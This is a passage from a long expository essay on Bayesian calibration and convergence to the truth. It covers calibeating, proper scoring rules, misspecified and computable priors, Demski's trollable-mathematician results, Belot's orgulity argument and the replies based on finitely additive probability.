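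The improved forecasts may be miscalibrated, so Foster and Hart also give a randomized procedure that calibeats another forecaster and is calibrated. A deterministic version calibeats and is continuously calibrated. If the original forecaster is an agent with a prior and a finite list of forecasts, the deterministic version depends only on past weather, so the earlier derivation turns it into a second prior. On every sequence, this second prior passes the smooth tests and has a long-run Brier score no higher than the first prior's refinement score.

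The original agent is certain that it doesn't need this protection, because it expects its calibration score to tend to zero. It would still lose nothing in the long run by starting with the second prior, and it would gain if it turned out to be miscalibrated.

### Other ways of scoring

The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules. Any decision based on a forecast defines another, whose penalties are the losses from that decision. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart 2025, current version June 2026) examines which guarantees still hold under other proper rules. Calibration holds for all bounded proper rules. Under such a rule, the penalty for announcing $c$ when the frequency is $d$ exceeds the lowest possible penalty by at most a constant times the distance between $c$ and $d$, so the excess goes to zero as the forecasts approach the frequencies.

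A forecaster who calibeats another under the Brier score can still do worse under a different scoring rule. Suppose half of all days are wet, and two forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Anna gives a 25% chance of rain on half the days and 75% on the other half. Ben says 50% on three quarters of the days, and on the rest he says 0% or 100% equally often. Both have a Brier score of 0.1875, so Ben calibeats Anna. The spherical rule gives a penalty of $1-q/\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}$ when the forecaster assigned probability $q$ to what happened. Under this rule, Anna's average penalty is about 0.209 and Ben's is about 0.220, so someone whose losses followed it would do better to use Anna's forecasts.

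Foster and Hart avoid this. They sort days by both forecasters' announcements at once. A randomized procedure that calibeats this finer sorting calibeats the original forecaster under every bounded proper rule. Their simple method of using past frequencies also works whenever the penalty changes smoothly enough with the forecast.

These results exclude log loss, which is unbounded. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, give the example of a forecaster who has seen $r$ wet days out of $n$ and announces $r/n$ as the probability that the next day is wet. If each day is wet independently with the same probability, the forecast approaches that probability, so the forecaster will almost surely be calibrated. But if the first three days are wet, the forecast for day 4 is 100%, and the log loss is infinite if day 4 is dry. Unless the probability of a wet day is 0 or 1, three wet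 days followed by a dry one have positive probability, so the forecaster's expected log loss is infinite.

Forecasting $(r+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$ instead gives 87.5% after three wet days. Its expected loss is finite for every such coin, so it dominates $r/n$, doing strictly better whatever the bias, even though $r/n$ is calibrated. The better forecast comes from a prior over the coin's bias, much like the counting agent's.

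Keeping forecasts away from 0 and 1, as the repaired prior does, prevents infinite log loss on any single day, but small gaps between forecast and frequency near 0 or 1 can still raise the average log loss substantially. Suppose it rains on 1% of certain days. A forecaster who says 0.01% on those days is off by less than one percentage point and has a Brier score only about 0.0001 worse than a forecaster who says 1%, but has an average log loss of about 0.092 instead of 0.056.

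## What happens when the truth lies outside the prior

People usually choose a prior by listing the hypotheses they find plausible and giving each some weight, rather than by designing it to pass calibration tests. They then conditionalize on what they observe. If the true process is on the list, then almost surely the agent's forecasts will be calibrated and its probability for any fixed proposition will converge. Both results hold because the agent is certain of them from the start and gives the true process positive weight. The martingale convergence theorem is what makes it certain of convergence. If the true process is not on the list, neither result is guaranteed, and both can fail at once.

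### Two wrong coins

Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to a coin that lands heads 1/3 of the time and 1/2 to a coin that lands heads 2/3 of the time. The coin is in fact fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 coin and each tail halves them, so when there have been $D$ more heads than tails, the odds are $2^D$ to 1. The agent's forecast of heads is

$$\frac13+\frac13\cdot\frac{2^D}{1+2^D}.$$

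| Lead of heads, $D$ | Odds for the 2/3 coin | Forecast of heads | Frequency of heads on the next toss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 5/9 ≈ 0.556 | 1/2 | +0.056 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 3/5 = 0.600 | 1/2 | +0.100 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 17/27 ≈ 0.630 | 1/2 | +0.130 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | ≈ 0.666 | 1/2 | +0.166 |

When tails lead, the forecasts are too low by the same amounts.

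The lead $D$ moves up or down by one with equal probability, so it almost surely visits every whole number infinitely often. The agent's beliefs therefore never settle. After 10,000 tosses the lead is typically about 80 in one direction, which gives odds of about $10^{24}$ to 1 for one of the coins. But the lead will eventually go just as far the other way, and the agent will become equally sure of the other coin.

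Calibration fails as well. The agent forecasts 60% whenever heads lead by two, which happens infinitely often, but heads follows only half the time. The difference between heads and tails is near zero for a vanishing share of tosses, so most forecasts are close to 1/3 or 2/3. Among forecasts of at least 1/2, the average forecast tends to 2/3 and its gap from the frequency of heads tends to 1/6, so the agent fails the high-low test. Smooth tests also detect the error. If a critic weights each forecast error by the forecast minus 1/2, the average tends to 1/36 instead of zero.

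When the coin is fair, a forecast near 2/3 adds about 0.059 to the average log loss per toss compared with a forecast of 1/2. Over the first thousand tosses, the agent will on average lose about 51 more than someone who always says 50%, a penalty it doesn't expect. It could avoid this by keeping equal weight on both coins in its prior, but conditionalization doesn't allow that, because each toss counts as much as the last, however often the evidence has reversed.

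A trader can profit from the reversals. Suppose the agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the coin is the 2/3 coin. The trader buys one for 33 cents when tails lead by one and sells it for 67 cents the next time heads lead by one. She makes about 33 cents each time and never risks more than 33 cents of her original money. With a fair coin, she can repeat this forever. A logical inductor cannot have this weakness, because no efficient trader can exploit it, and *Logical Induction* proves that its prices converge.

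The agent is still coherent. Under its own prior, the expected number of these round trips is only 1/2, and the trader's expected profit is zero, because she may be left holding a worthless ticket. The agent gives probability zero to the endless reversals that a fair coin almost surely produces.

### A wider prior

The counting agent, whose prior is uniform over the coin's bias, does much better. Its forecasts approach 50%, and its expected extra log loss over the first thousand fair tosses is about 2.7 instead of 51. Its prior only had to cover the range of biases, without singling out the fair coin.

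But every hypothesis in this prior treats the days as independent, so the agent failed Dawid's test on days after rain in the earlier example, where rain followed 80% of wet days and 20% of dry days. This weather is a Markov chain, a process in which each day's chances depend only on the day before.

In that example, the agent's beliefs settle on a bias of 1/2, but its log loss is about 0.19 higher per day than it would be if it forecast with the chain's true probabilities. It could fix this by keeping separate counts for days after rain and days after dry weather, which amounts to using a wider prior.

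As before, the counting agent also fails when wet and dry spells alternate and keep getting longer. Suppose it rains for 5 days, stays dry for 25, then rains for 125, with each spell five times as long as the last. When a spell ends, it makes up about four fifths of the record, so the frequency of rain and the agent's forecasts both swing between about 1/6 and 5/6.

| Latest spell | Days so far | Frequency of rain so far | Forecast for the next day | Average forecast so far | Gap |
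|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 wet | 5 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.710 | −0.290 |
| 25 dry | 30 | 0.167 | 0.188 | 0.434 | +0.267 |
| 125 wet | 155 | 0.839 | 0.834 | 0.622 | −0.217 |
| 625 dry | 780 | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.394 | +0.227 |
| 3,125 wet | 3,905 | 0.834 | 0.833 | 0.611 | −0.223 |

The forecast for the next day is always close to the frequency of rain so far, but the average of past forecasts is not. During a wet spell, the forecast rises from 1/6 to 5/6 while it rains every day. At the ends of later spells, the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of rain approaches 0.22 in size and keeps changing sign.

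The agent's beliefs about the bias also swing, and it becomes more confident each time. After 3,905 days, it is nearly certain that the bias is within about two percentage points of 83%. After the long dry spell that follows, it is even more certain that the bias is near 17%.

This failure is less severe than the last one in one respect. After 3,905 days the agent's average log loss is about 0.45 a day, compared with 0.69 for a forecaster who always says 50%. An agent can therefore predict better than that forecaster even if its beliefs never settle.

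Separate counts for wet and dry days help here too. Nearly every day has the same weather as the day before, so an agent with these counts soon gives a probability near one to the weather staying the same. It is badly wrong only when the weather changes. These changes follow a simple schedule, so a critic can select days 6, 156, 3,906 and so on, when dry spells begin. The agent is nearly certain of rain on these days, but it never rains. A still wider prior could include the schedule, but no prior can include every pattern that would make it fail.

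### Learning the wrong distribution

So far, the failures have come from priors that exclude the truth and everything like it. A prior can instead give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, as the uniform prior does for coins. In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), the statistician Freedman examined whether this is enough to make a prior safe when observations are drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution.

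If there are only finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin or a die, the agent almost surely learns the true distribution if and only if its prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that distribution. Statisticians call such a prior consistent at that distribution. With infinitely many possible outcomes, the same condition does not guarantee consistency.

Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, give an example that we can put in terms of waiting times. It rains each day with probability 1/4, independently, and an agent records how many days it waits for each rainy day. The waiting times follow a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. The agent can start with a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this distribution and still, almost surely, become certain of a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

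The resulting forecasts are badly miscalibrated. The agent comes to assign a 25% probability to waits of more than one day, which happen 75% of the time.

We can build such a prior by giving weight 1/2 to the wrong distribution and spreading the rest over copies of the true distribution, each altered to exclude waits longer than some number $k$ that varies from copy to copy. With a large enough $k$, a copy is as close to the true distribution as we like, but the first wait longer than $k$ rules it out. For $k=20$, the first such wait comes after about 315 observations on average.

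Each observation multiplies the odds of the truth against the wrong distribution by a geometric mean of 9. A copy that the data don't refute for 315 observations can thus overcome a prior disadvantage of about $9^{315}$, or $10^{300}$. If its prior weight is far smaller than $10^{-300}$, it almost certainly won't overtake the wrong distribution before the data refute it. If the prior weights of all the copies fall fast enough, the wrong distribution keeps most of the posterior weight.

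Freedman explains that at any stage the agent has data about only finitely many outcomes but must draw conclusions about all of them. A prior with a "serious prejudice about the shape of the tails" can then do great harm. In the example, each copy is certain that waits above some length never occur.

In 1965, Freedman proved that the pairs of a prior and a true distribution for which the agent learns the truth form a meagre set, so failure to learn the truth is typical in the topological sense. Yet an earlier theorem by Joseph Doob implies that each agent is certain it will learn the truth, because its prior gives probability one to the set of distributions it would learn if they were true.

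This resembles the conflict between Dawid's theorem and Belot's. But Freedman also found priors that are consistent at every distribution, while no prior is high-low calibrated on every sequence, so Belot considers the situation worse for calibration than for consistency.

Some of Freedman's better priors are made by breaking a stick. The agent breaks a random fraction off a stick of length 1, and the length of that piece is the probability of outcome 1. It then breaks a random fraction off what remains to get the probability of outcome 2, and so on. If these fractions are independent, can fall in any interval between 0 and 1, and have averages that add up to infinity, the prior is consistent at every distribution. An agent can also have almost any opinions about the first thousand outcomes and use stick-breaking only for the rest.

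According to Diaconis and Freedman, Bayesians responded to the earlier counterexamples with "Oh, nobody would ever use a prior like that." Diaconis and Freedman answered with a prior that a practising Bayesian had proposed for estimating a quantity from repeated measurements whose errors follow an unknown distribution symmetric around zero. The quantity has a standard normal prior. The error distribution has a Dirichlet prior, a common choice for unknown probabilities, centred on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution and made symmetric.

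Suppose the true value is 0 and the distribution of errors has three peaks, with the tallest in the middle. For some distributions of this kind, the agent's estimate from a large sample will be near either $\gamma$ or $-\gamma$, for some nonzero number $\gamma$, with about an even chance of each. The sample mean or median would converge to 0.

For these distributions, the agent's estimate is nearly the same as if the agent assumed the errors followed the Cauchy curve. That curve fits the three-peaked data best when centered at either of two wrong values, one on each side of the truth. As with the two coins, the data give no lasting reason to prefer either. The problem does not arise if the error distribution has a single peak and falls steadily on both sides.

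In a comment printed with Diaconis and Freedman's article, Andrew Barron blamed the choice of a Dirichlet prior. That prior gives the data a probability exponentially smaller than any model of independent draws does, so the agent's log loss exceeds the loss of those models by an amount proportional to the amount of data. If the agent gave such a model any positive weight, its log loss could never exceed that model's by more than a constant. Barron's criticism gives a practical way to recognize some bad priors, but it also shows that experts can propose a prior in good faith without noticing the problem.

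### The nearest wrong hypothesis

When a prior excludes the truth, the agent's beliefs often still develop in a predictable way. Berk's 1966 paper *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* showed that, under certain conditions, the agent's probability concentrates on a set of hypotheses that depends on the model, the prior and the true distribution.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended results of this kind to models with infinitely many parameters. The agent's probability concentrates near the hypotheses that minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For a single toss or observation, this is the extra log loss one expects from forecasting with the hypothesis instead of the true probabilities. For a fair coin, it is

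$$-\tfrac12\ln\big(4q(1-q)\big)$$

for a hypothesis that says heads has probability $q$. The value is 0.059 for both $q=1/3$ and $q=2/3$, so neither hypothesis is nearer. Berk's article includes an example in which the agent's beliefs do not converge at all within the set of nearest hypotheses, as happens with the two coins.

Breaking the tie in the two-coin example settles the agent's beliefs but doesn't make it calibrated. If the true bias is 0.51, the 2/3 coin is slightly nearer, and the lead of heads grows by 0.02 per toss on average, which outgrows the random swings after a few thousand tosses. The agent becomes certain of the 2/3 coin, so its forecasts approach 66.7% while heads comes up 51% of the time. If the bias is 0.500001, its beliefs also converge in theory, but the average lead takes about 250 billion tosses to become as large as the swings.

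A wrong hypothesis can still give good forecasts for some purposes. Grünwald's *Safe Probability* (2016) gives the example of models that successfully identify a document's topics by treating its words as independent. Nobody would use such a model to predict the next word of a text, but an agent that conditionalizes on it can make that prediction as readily as any other. Grünwald complains that Bayesian inference has no way to identify which predictions are safe.

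He proposes stating which uses of a distribution are safe. Suppose someone knows that an event has a 90% chance overall, but not how that chance depends on a signal. If they ignore the signal and forecast 90%, their average loss will be exactly what they expect, provided the stakes don't depend on the signal.

The counting agent is in the same position when the weather follows the Markov chain. Suppose it sells 50-cent tickets that pay $1 if it rains the next day. In the long run, it breaks even with a customer who buys a ticket every day but loses an average of 30 cents per ticket to one who buys only after wet days.

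A prior's forecasts can be calibrated even if the prior does not contain the truth. Grünwald notes that weather forecasters are often calibrated and predict well, though they are unlikely to announce the correct probability given all their measurements of pressure and temperature. They need the errors in their model to be unrelated to the tests or bets that matter. They cannot check this by conditionalization if every hypothesis in the prior has the same fault.

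### What a computable agent can learn

A perfectly regular world can also lie outside the prior. Putnam showed that if a program can calculate an agent's forecasts, some computable sequence contradicts them every day. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot asks how much such an agent can still learn about computable sequences.

He first considers programs that only guess the next bit and may sometimes run forever without answering. Such a program learns a sequence if it fails to guess correctly on only finitely many days, and weakly learns it if the share of days on which it fails tends to zero. No program learns every computable sequence, but one program weakly learns them all.

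On day $n$, this program runs the first $\log_2 n$ entries from a list of all programs side by side. It looks for one that reproduces the record so far and then outputs another bit, which it uses as its guess. If the guess is wrong, the program that produced it no longer reproduces the record, so it never supplies another guess. There are therefore at most about 20 wrong guesses in the first million days. There may be many more days without any guess, since the program that generates the sequence may come late in the list, but only finitely many.

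Belot then shows how to turn any guessing program into a computable prior. After each record, the forecast starts at 50%. If the guessing program answers after $k$ steps, the forecast moves by $10^{-(k+1)}$ towards its guess. We can calculate the forecast to any desired accuracy by running the program for long enough, even if we never learn whether it will answer, because a late answer would change the forecast very little. The more probable outcome under this prior always matches the program's guess, so in this sense a Bayesian agent can match any computable guesser.

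But the agent never becomes confident, since all its forecasts lie between 49% and 51%. Suppose it learns a sequence with infinitely many wet days. Eventually, the agent always gives the correct outcome the higher probability, so it rains on every day with a forecast above 50%, and the gap on those days approaches −0.49 or worse. The agent therefore fails the high-low test, and its log loss is hardly better than that of someone who always says 50%.

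No construction can remove this limitation in general. If an agent becomes as confident as possible on every sequence in a collection, then a single program can generate a list that includes all of those sequences. Belot shows this by picking a threshold above 50% that the agent's forecasts never equal exactly. A program can then always determine whether a forecast is above or below the threshold, so it always produces a guess. Programs that always produce a guess can learn only collections that fit within such a list.

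Programs that sometimes fail to answer can learn larger sets of sequences. Call a sequence self-describing if it begins with $k$ dry days and then a wet one, where $k$ is the number of a program that generates the whole sequence. To learn all such sequences, a program predicts "dry" until the first wet day, counts the dry days before it, and then runs the program with that number. This last step may run forever if the sequence isn't self-describing. On some sequences, the Bayesian agent that matches this learning program must keep making forecasts arbitrarily close to 50%, however much data it sees.

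An agent with a computable prior can therefore learn all the self-describing sequences only if it gives some probability to sequences that no program generates. But if the agent knows that its data come from some program, it apparently should give those sequences zero probability. Solomonoff's universal prior is exempt from these limits only because no program can calculate its forecasts.

### Driving beliefs with true theorems

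Beliefs can also fail to settle when the evidence consists of mathematical proofs. Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* concerns an agent that assigns probabilities to sentences of arithmetic and conditionalizes on theorems as it learns them. The agent's probabilities are computable, obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and are never zero for a theorem.

For any sentence $x$ that the agent is unsure about, there is some theorem $t$ with $P(t\mid x)\le 1/2$. Otherwise, a program could separate every theorem from every sentence that arithmetic refutes by checking whether each has probability above 1/2 given $x$. Logicians have proved that no program can do this.

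Now suppose the agent sees the sentence "if $x$, then $t$", which is also a theorem because $t$ is. Conditionalizing on it removes only the possibilities in which $x$ is true and $t$ is false. These make up at least half the probability of $x$ and none of the probability of not-$x$, so the odds for $x$ fall by at least half.

Repeating this ten times takes an agent from 50% to below 0.1%. Theorems of the form "if not-$x$, then $t$" have the opposite effect, and enough of them take the agent above 99.9%. If arithmetic can neither prove nor refute $x$, someone can drive the agent's belief up and down forever while telling it only truths. If arithmetic settles $x$, the agent can still become almost certain of the wrong answer before it sees the proof. Demski was less worried about hostile teachers than about agents that mislead themselves by the order in which they look for proofs.

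The cause is again that the prior excludes the truth. If the agent gave some positive probability $w$ to $x$ and all the theorems of arithmetic being true together, learning a theorem could never rule that out, so the probability of $x$ could not fall below $w$. Since the probability of $x$ can fall as low as we like, $w$ must be zero. The agent gives each theorem a positive probability but gives probability zero to all of them being true together.

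Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior by Sam Eisenstat that avoids the problem. The prior covers both which sentences are true and the order in which the agent will hear them. Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution that gives positive weight to every sentence. The prior models each announcement as a random draw from $\mu$, redrawn whenever it contradicts the earlier announcements by the rules of propositional logic. When the agent hears $S$ as the tenth announcement, it conditionalizes on "the tenth announcement is $S$", not on $S$ alone.

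No sequence of announcements that leaves $S$ undecided can push the agent's probability for $S$ below $\mu(S)$, because $S$ might be announced next, or above $1-\mu(\text{not-}S)$, because its negation might be. Eisenstat also proved that the agent's beliefs converge to values that depend only on which sentences it eventually hears, not on their order.

This does not prevent all large swings. A reader commented on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* that the weights $\mu$ must sum to one, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a weight above 1%. For any other sentence, the limits allow the probability to fall below 1%, and all but finitely many sentences can swing almost all the way between 0 and 1 before settling.

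The convergence does not make the agent calibrated either. We can choose $\mu$ without regard to which sentences are true, so it can give each of a long list of unrelated sentences nine times the weight of its negation. If it also gives negligible weight to compound sentences about them, the agent will assign each a probability near 90%, even if only 10% are true. Learning that one is false will hardly change the agent's belief in the next.

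### Settled beliefs and calibrated forecasts

An agent's forecasts can also be calibrated while its beliefs never settle. Suppose the coin is fair, and an agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses on which the chance of heads at toss $n$ is

$$\frac12+\frac{1}{4n^{1/4}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac12-\frac{1}{4n^{1/4}}.$$

The agent's forecast always lies between the two hypotheses' forecasts, so it approaches 1/2 as they do. If the coin is fair, the agent almost surely passes every test based on a fixed selection rule. But toss $n$ shifts the logarithm of the odds between the hypotheses by about $n^{-1/4}$, upward for heads and downward for tails. These shifts shrink too slowly for their sum to converge, so the odds swing without limit in both directions. After 10,000 tosses, the odds have about a one in three chance of exceeding a million to one in favor of one of the hypotheses, even though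 both hypotheses' forecasts are within 2.5 percentage points of 50%.

When the truth lies outside the prior, settled beliefs and good forecasts don't imply each other. This agent forecasts well although its beliefs are unsettled, while the two-coin agent has settled beliefs but forecasts badly if the true bias is 0.51.

In 1999, Freedman studied Bayesian estimates of unknown functions and of long lists of parameters. He concluded that the details of the prior determine both whether the estimates converge to the truth and how often the agent's intervals contain the true value, which is a form of calibration. The data outweigh the prior only when there are many more observations than parameters.

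## Whether certainty of one's own success is irrational

A coherent agent can fail in all these ways, but if its probabilities are countably additive, it must be certain from the start that it won't. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) argues that this certainty is a defect in the Bayesian account of rationality. His main argument concerns learning whether a hypothesis is true, and he then extends it to calibration.

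### Will the rain ever stop?

Suppose an agent wants to know whether the rain will ever stop for good. Let $R$ be the set of infinite weather sequences with only finitely many wet days. $R$ is countable, because the finite record up to the last wet day determines the rest of the sequence. $R$ is also dense, meaning that every finite record begins some sequence in $R$, since every later day could be dry. But rain could also keep returning after any finite record, so no such record settles the question.

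Belot sets a low standard for success. If the rain stops for good, the agent's probability for $R$ must be at least 1/2 from some day on. If it doesn't, the probability must be below 1/2 from some day on.

An agent certain that a fair coin decides the weather always gives $R$ probability zero, so it fails on every sequence in $R$ and succeeds on all others. Someone who finds this dogmatic might prefer a prior that is open-minded about $R$. Belot calls a prior open-minded about $R$ if, after any record, some further data would bring the probability of $R$ to at least 1/2 and other further data would bring it below 1/2.

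We can build such a prior by giving probability 1/2 to the fair coin and 1/2 to $R$. Within $R$, the agent gives probability $1/[(k+1)(k+2)]$ to day $k$ being the last wet day, where $k=0$ means that it never rains. It treats the days before the last wet day as fair tosses. On day $n$, if the most recent wet day was day $j$, the odds of $R$ against the fair coin are

$$\frac{1}{n+2}+\frac{2^{\,n-j+1}}{(j+1)(j+2)} .$$

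The second term doubles with every dry day and falls back when it rains. Suppose it rains exactly when the agent's probability for $R$ has reached 1/2.

| Days | Weather | Probability afterwards that the rain stops for good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wet | 40% |
| 2–3 | dry | 61% |
| 4 | wet | 19% |
| 5–8 | dry | 54% |
| 9 | wet | 10% |
| 10–15 | dry | 55% |
| 16 | wet | 6% |
| 17–24 | dry | 63% |
| 25 | wet | 4% |

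If this continues forever, the rain never stops for good, but the agent infinitely often assigns a probability of at least 1/2 to its stopping for good. Belot says that such a sequence "flummoxes" the prior.

Typical sequences flummox every agent with an open-minded prior, in that the agent never stops changing sides. For any number $k$, every finite record can be extended so that the agent changes sides at least $k$ times, so the sequences with fewer than $k$ changes form a nowhere dense set. The sequences on which the agent eventually stops changing sides are the union of these sets over all $k$, which is meagre. Open-mindedness therefore enlarges the set of failures from a countable set to a typical one, although each agent gives its own failures probability zero.

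### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. On some problems every prior fails on infinitely many sequences, and open-minded priors fail on typical ones.
2. A Bayesian agent must give probability zero to the set of sequences on which it fails.
3. It can be rational to think that there is some chance of failing at such a problem.
4. Therefore Bayesianism forbids a rational attitude, and it is wrong as an account of rationality.

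The second premise holds only for questions that the infinite sequence would answer. Belot contrasts such questions with one about a coin that may be a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses reveal the coin's bias but not its denomination, so a Bayesian doesn't expect to learn the denomination. Bayesians can therefore admit some limits on what they can learn, but they must be as confident about the rain problem as about learning a coin's bias.

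Belot objects to Bayesians' certainty of success rather than to failure itself, since any other open-minded rule for guessing the answer from the record also fails on typical sequences. He imagines someone choosing a prior who likes one but worries about the sequences on which it fails. If there are countably many, they can move a little probability onto those sequences, but the new prior will fail on others. They might then reasonably adopt a prior while thinking that it could still fail, but no countably additive prior allows for that doubt.

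One could reply that the sequences on which an agent fails are sceptical scenarios, which we may ignore. Belot answers that this would be a strange use of the term, since in this problem the observations eventually refute every false sequence.

Another reply is to forbid open-minded priors. One objection uses the example of someone who watches a physical system, such as Saturn's tumbling moon Hyperion, and thinks its motion is probably chaotic but possibly periodic with a very complicated pattern. It's hard to see why rationality should require this person to expect that some finite record could settle the matter.

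Forbidding open-minded priors wouldn't help with calibration anyway, because every prior fails the high-low test on typical sequences, whether or not it is open-minded.

### Topology as a measure of size

In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues reject topological size as a standard for probabilities. Nielsen and Stewart explain in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that Cisewski and colleagues take the argument to require that nobody give probability one to a meagre (topologically small) set. That rule would forbid anyone to believe that a coin is fair, since the set of sequences in which the frequency of heads converges to 50% is meagre.

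A stricter rule, that every meagre set must have probability zero, would be worse. Cisewski and colleagues proved that on typical sequences the frequency of rain so far comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, infinitely often, so the rule would require everyone to be certain that the weather behaves this way.

Nielsen and Stewart answer that the argument needs neither rule, because its third premise is only about what is permitted. They compare it with de Finetti's example of a lottery with one ticket for every whole number, which he thought a rational person may, but need not, consider fair. Countable additivity forbids considering it fair, because the tickets' equal probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity, never to one. Reading Belot's argument as a claim about what is permitted seems right, since he ends by complaining that Bayesianism forbids "a reasonable epistemological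 modesty".

On this reading, topology only helps show that the problem is hard enough to make doubt reasonable. In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, Huttegger questions even that role. He sees no reason to expect a general principle connecting topology, a theory of closeness and limits, with probability, a theory of rational belief. Nielsen and Stewart are somewhat sympathetic, and think a convincing argument would have to explain when and why confidence should follow topological typicality.

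The objection applies equally to the claim that miscalibration is typical, but doubt about calibration doesn't depend on that claim. Someone with the counting agent's prior can worry about strictly alternating weather without asking how many sequences resemble it.

### Problems on which success is typical

Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, asks which problems create the conflict. Suppose the bits are the binary digits of an unknown number between 0 and 1. After $n$ bits, the agent knows the number to within $2^{-n}$. If its prior gives every finite record positive probability, its estimate converges to the truth on every sequence. Zaffora Blando proves the same for every continuous quantity, meaning one that a long enough record determines to any desired precision. Success is also typical for several classes of quantities that are close to continuous, but every sufficiently complex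 class contains problems on which failure is typical.

Whether the rain ever stops is far from continuous, because no finite record narrows down the answer. The same is true of whether an agent will be calibrated in the limit. Continuity instead helps with calibration by making the tests smooth. As we have seen, some priors pass every smooth test on every sequence. An agent with such a prior is hardly arrogant to be certain of passing, because it is a theorem that it will.

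The counting agent is just as certain of passing smooth tests, but it fails them on typical sequences. In the Banach–Mazur game, Player 2 can write dry days until nearly the whole record is dry, then double its length with wet days. The average forecast is then about 0.35 below the frequency of rain. This certainty seems harder to defend than certainty about the rain problem, because every prior fails somewhere on the rain problem, while anyone worried about smooth tests could have chosen a prior that never fails them.

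### Which possibilities to take seriously

Huttegger also doubts that open-mindedness is as desirable as it sounds. No agent can be open-minded about every set of sequences, because it can give positive probability to only countably many individual sequences and will never change its mind about the others. Closed-mindedness can also be reasonable. Suppose someone is sure that the weather behaves like repeated tosses of one coin, and spreads their belief over all the rational biases. After the first wet day, they are certain that rain will always return. This certainty is unreasonable only if their prior was. Huttegger's reply weakens the argument about convergence, but it doesn't affect calibration, which doesn't require open-mindedness.

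Huttegger's main reply is that infinite sequences are idealizations. For an agent that gives every finite record positive probability, each of those records is compatible with both eventual success and eventual failure. Huttegger therefore adopts Andrey Kolmogorov's 1948 proposal to treat two events as the same if the prior gives probability zero to the cases in which exactly one of them happens. The agent assigns probability zero to its own failure, so under this proposal failure is the same as the impossible event, and convergence to the truth has no exceptions.

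This step works for calibration too, since Dawid's theorem also gives failure probability zero. But the agent's prior determines which events count as the same. Under a fair-coin prior, "the frequency of rain settles at 70%" counts as the same as the impossible event, while under the prior for a coin of bias 0.7 it counts as the same as the certain event. Huttegger acknowledges that the proposal magnifies such differences between agents. He argues that it does more than hide the failures, because finite observations cannot make the distinctions it removes. But an agent that gives weight 1/2 to each of these two coins still treats "settles at 50%" and "settles at 70%" as different events, although no finite record distinguishes them conclusively either. A critic who distrusts the prior has little reason to let it determine which distinctions matter.

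Huttegger (2022) took the worry further in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*. He wrote that the central issue is that some hypotheses may stay beyond finite inquiry, however much evidence one has. He concluded that standard probability theory cannot adequately capture this and proposed a nonstandard framework instead.

### Giving up countable additivity

In *Bayesian Humility* (2016), Adam Elga replies by keeping coherence but requiring probabilities to add up only for finitely many disjoint events. The convergence theorem then no longer holds for every prior. In Elga's example, as described in *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020), an agent considers the hypothesis that the long-run frequency is 90% and gives probability one to becoming certain of the wrong answer.

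We can build a prior with these properties by supposing that the chance of rain changes once. Let $P_m$ be the distribution under which the chance of rain is 10% on each of the first $m$ days and 90% on every later day. For each event $E$, let $A(E)$ be a generalized limit of $P_m(E)$ as $m$ grows. A generalized limit equals the ordinary limit where one exists and consistently assigns a value where none does. $A$ is finitely additive. It resembles a prior that draws the day of the change from de Finetti's lottery, so that the change is certain to come but has probability zero of coming by any given day.

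On finite records, $A$ therefore matches a coin with a constant 10% chance of rain, yet it gives probability one to a long-run frequency of 90%. Let $B$ be the same with 10% and 90% exchanged, and let the agent's prior be $\tfrac12A+\tfrac12B$. Suppose the frequency of rain settles at 90%. The record then increasingly favours $B$, which implies a long-run frequency of 10%, so the agent becomes certain of 10%. If the frequency settles at 10%, the agent becomes certain of 90%. The agent gives these two cases a total probability of one, so it is certain that it will be misled.

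Cisewski and colleagues disputed the mathematics of Elga's example, but gave a version of it in which the agent's probability for the hypothesis stays at 1/2 forever. Nielsen and Stewart then proved two more general results.

A set is typical if its complement is meagre. There is a finitely additive probability $U$ that gives every event either 0 or 1 and gives 1 to every typical set. An agent could put 10% of its prior on $U$ and 90% on the counting agent's prior. It would then give at least a 10% chance to failing on any problem where its set of failures is typical.

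An agent can doubt its own success whatever probabilities it assigns to finite records. It can keep those probabilities and extend them so that every set with a meagre complement has probability one.

Gong and colleagues object that neither result makes an agent modest in the ordinary sense. Because $U$ gives every finite record probability 0 or 1, it follows a single path through the possible records. $U$ also gives probability 1 to the weather eventually leaving that path. When it does, conditionalization eliminates $U$ and leaves the counting agent's prior. The agent at first gives 10% to the hypothesis that the frequency of rain swings forever between 0 and 1, but gives it zero after the weather leaves the path. If the hypothesis is true, the agent is then certain of a falsehood and acts exactly as it would if it were certain of a truth, so its initial doubt does not affect its later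 decisions.

Under the second result, the agent starts out certain that the frequency will swing between 0 and 1, and no observation can change that. Mixing this prior with an ordinary one that assigns the same probabilities to finite records removes the certainty, but observations still can't change the probability that the frequency will swing, so if it starts at 10%, it stays at 10%.

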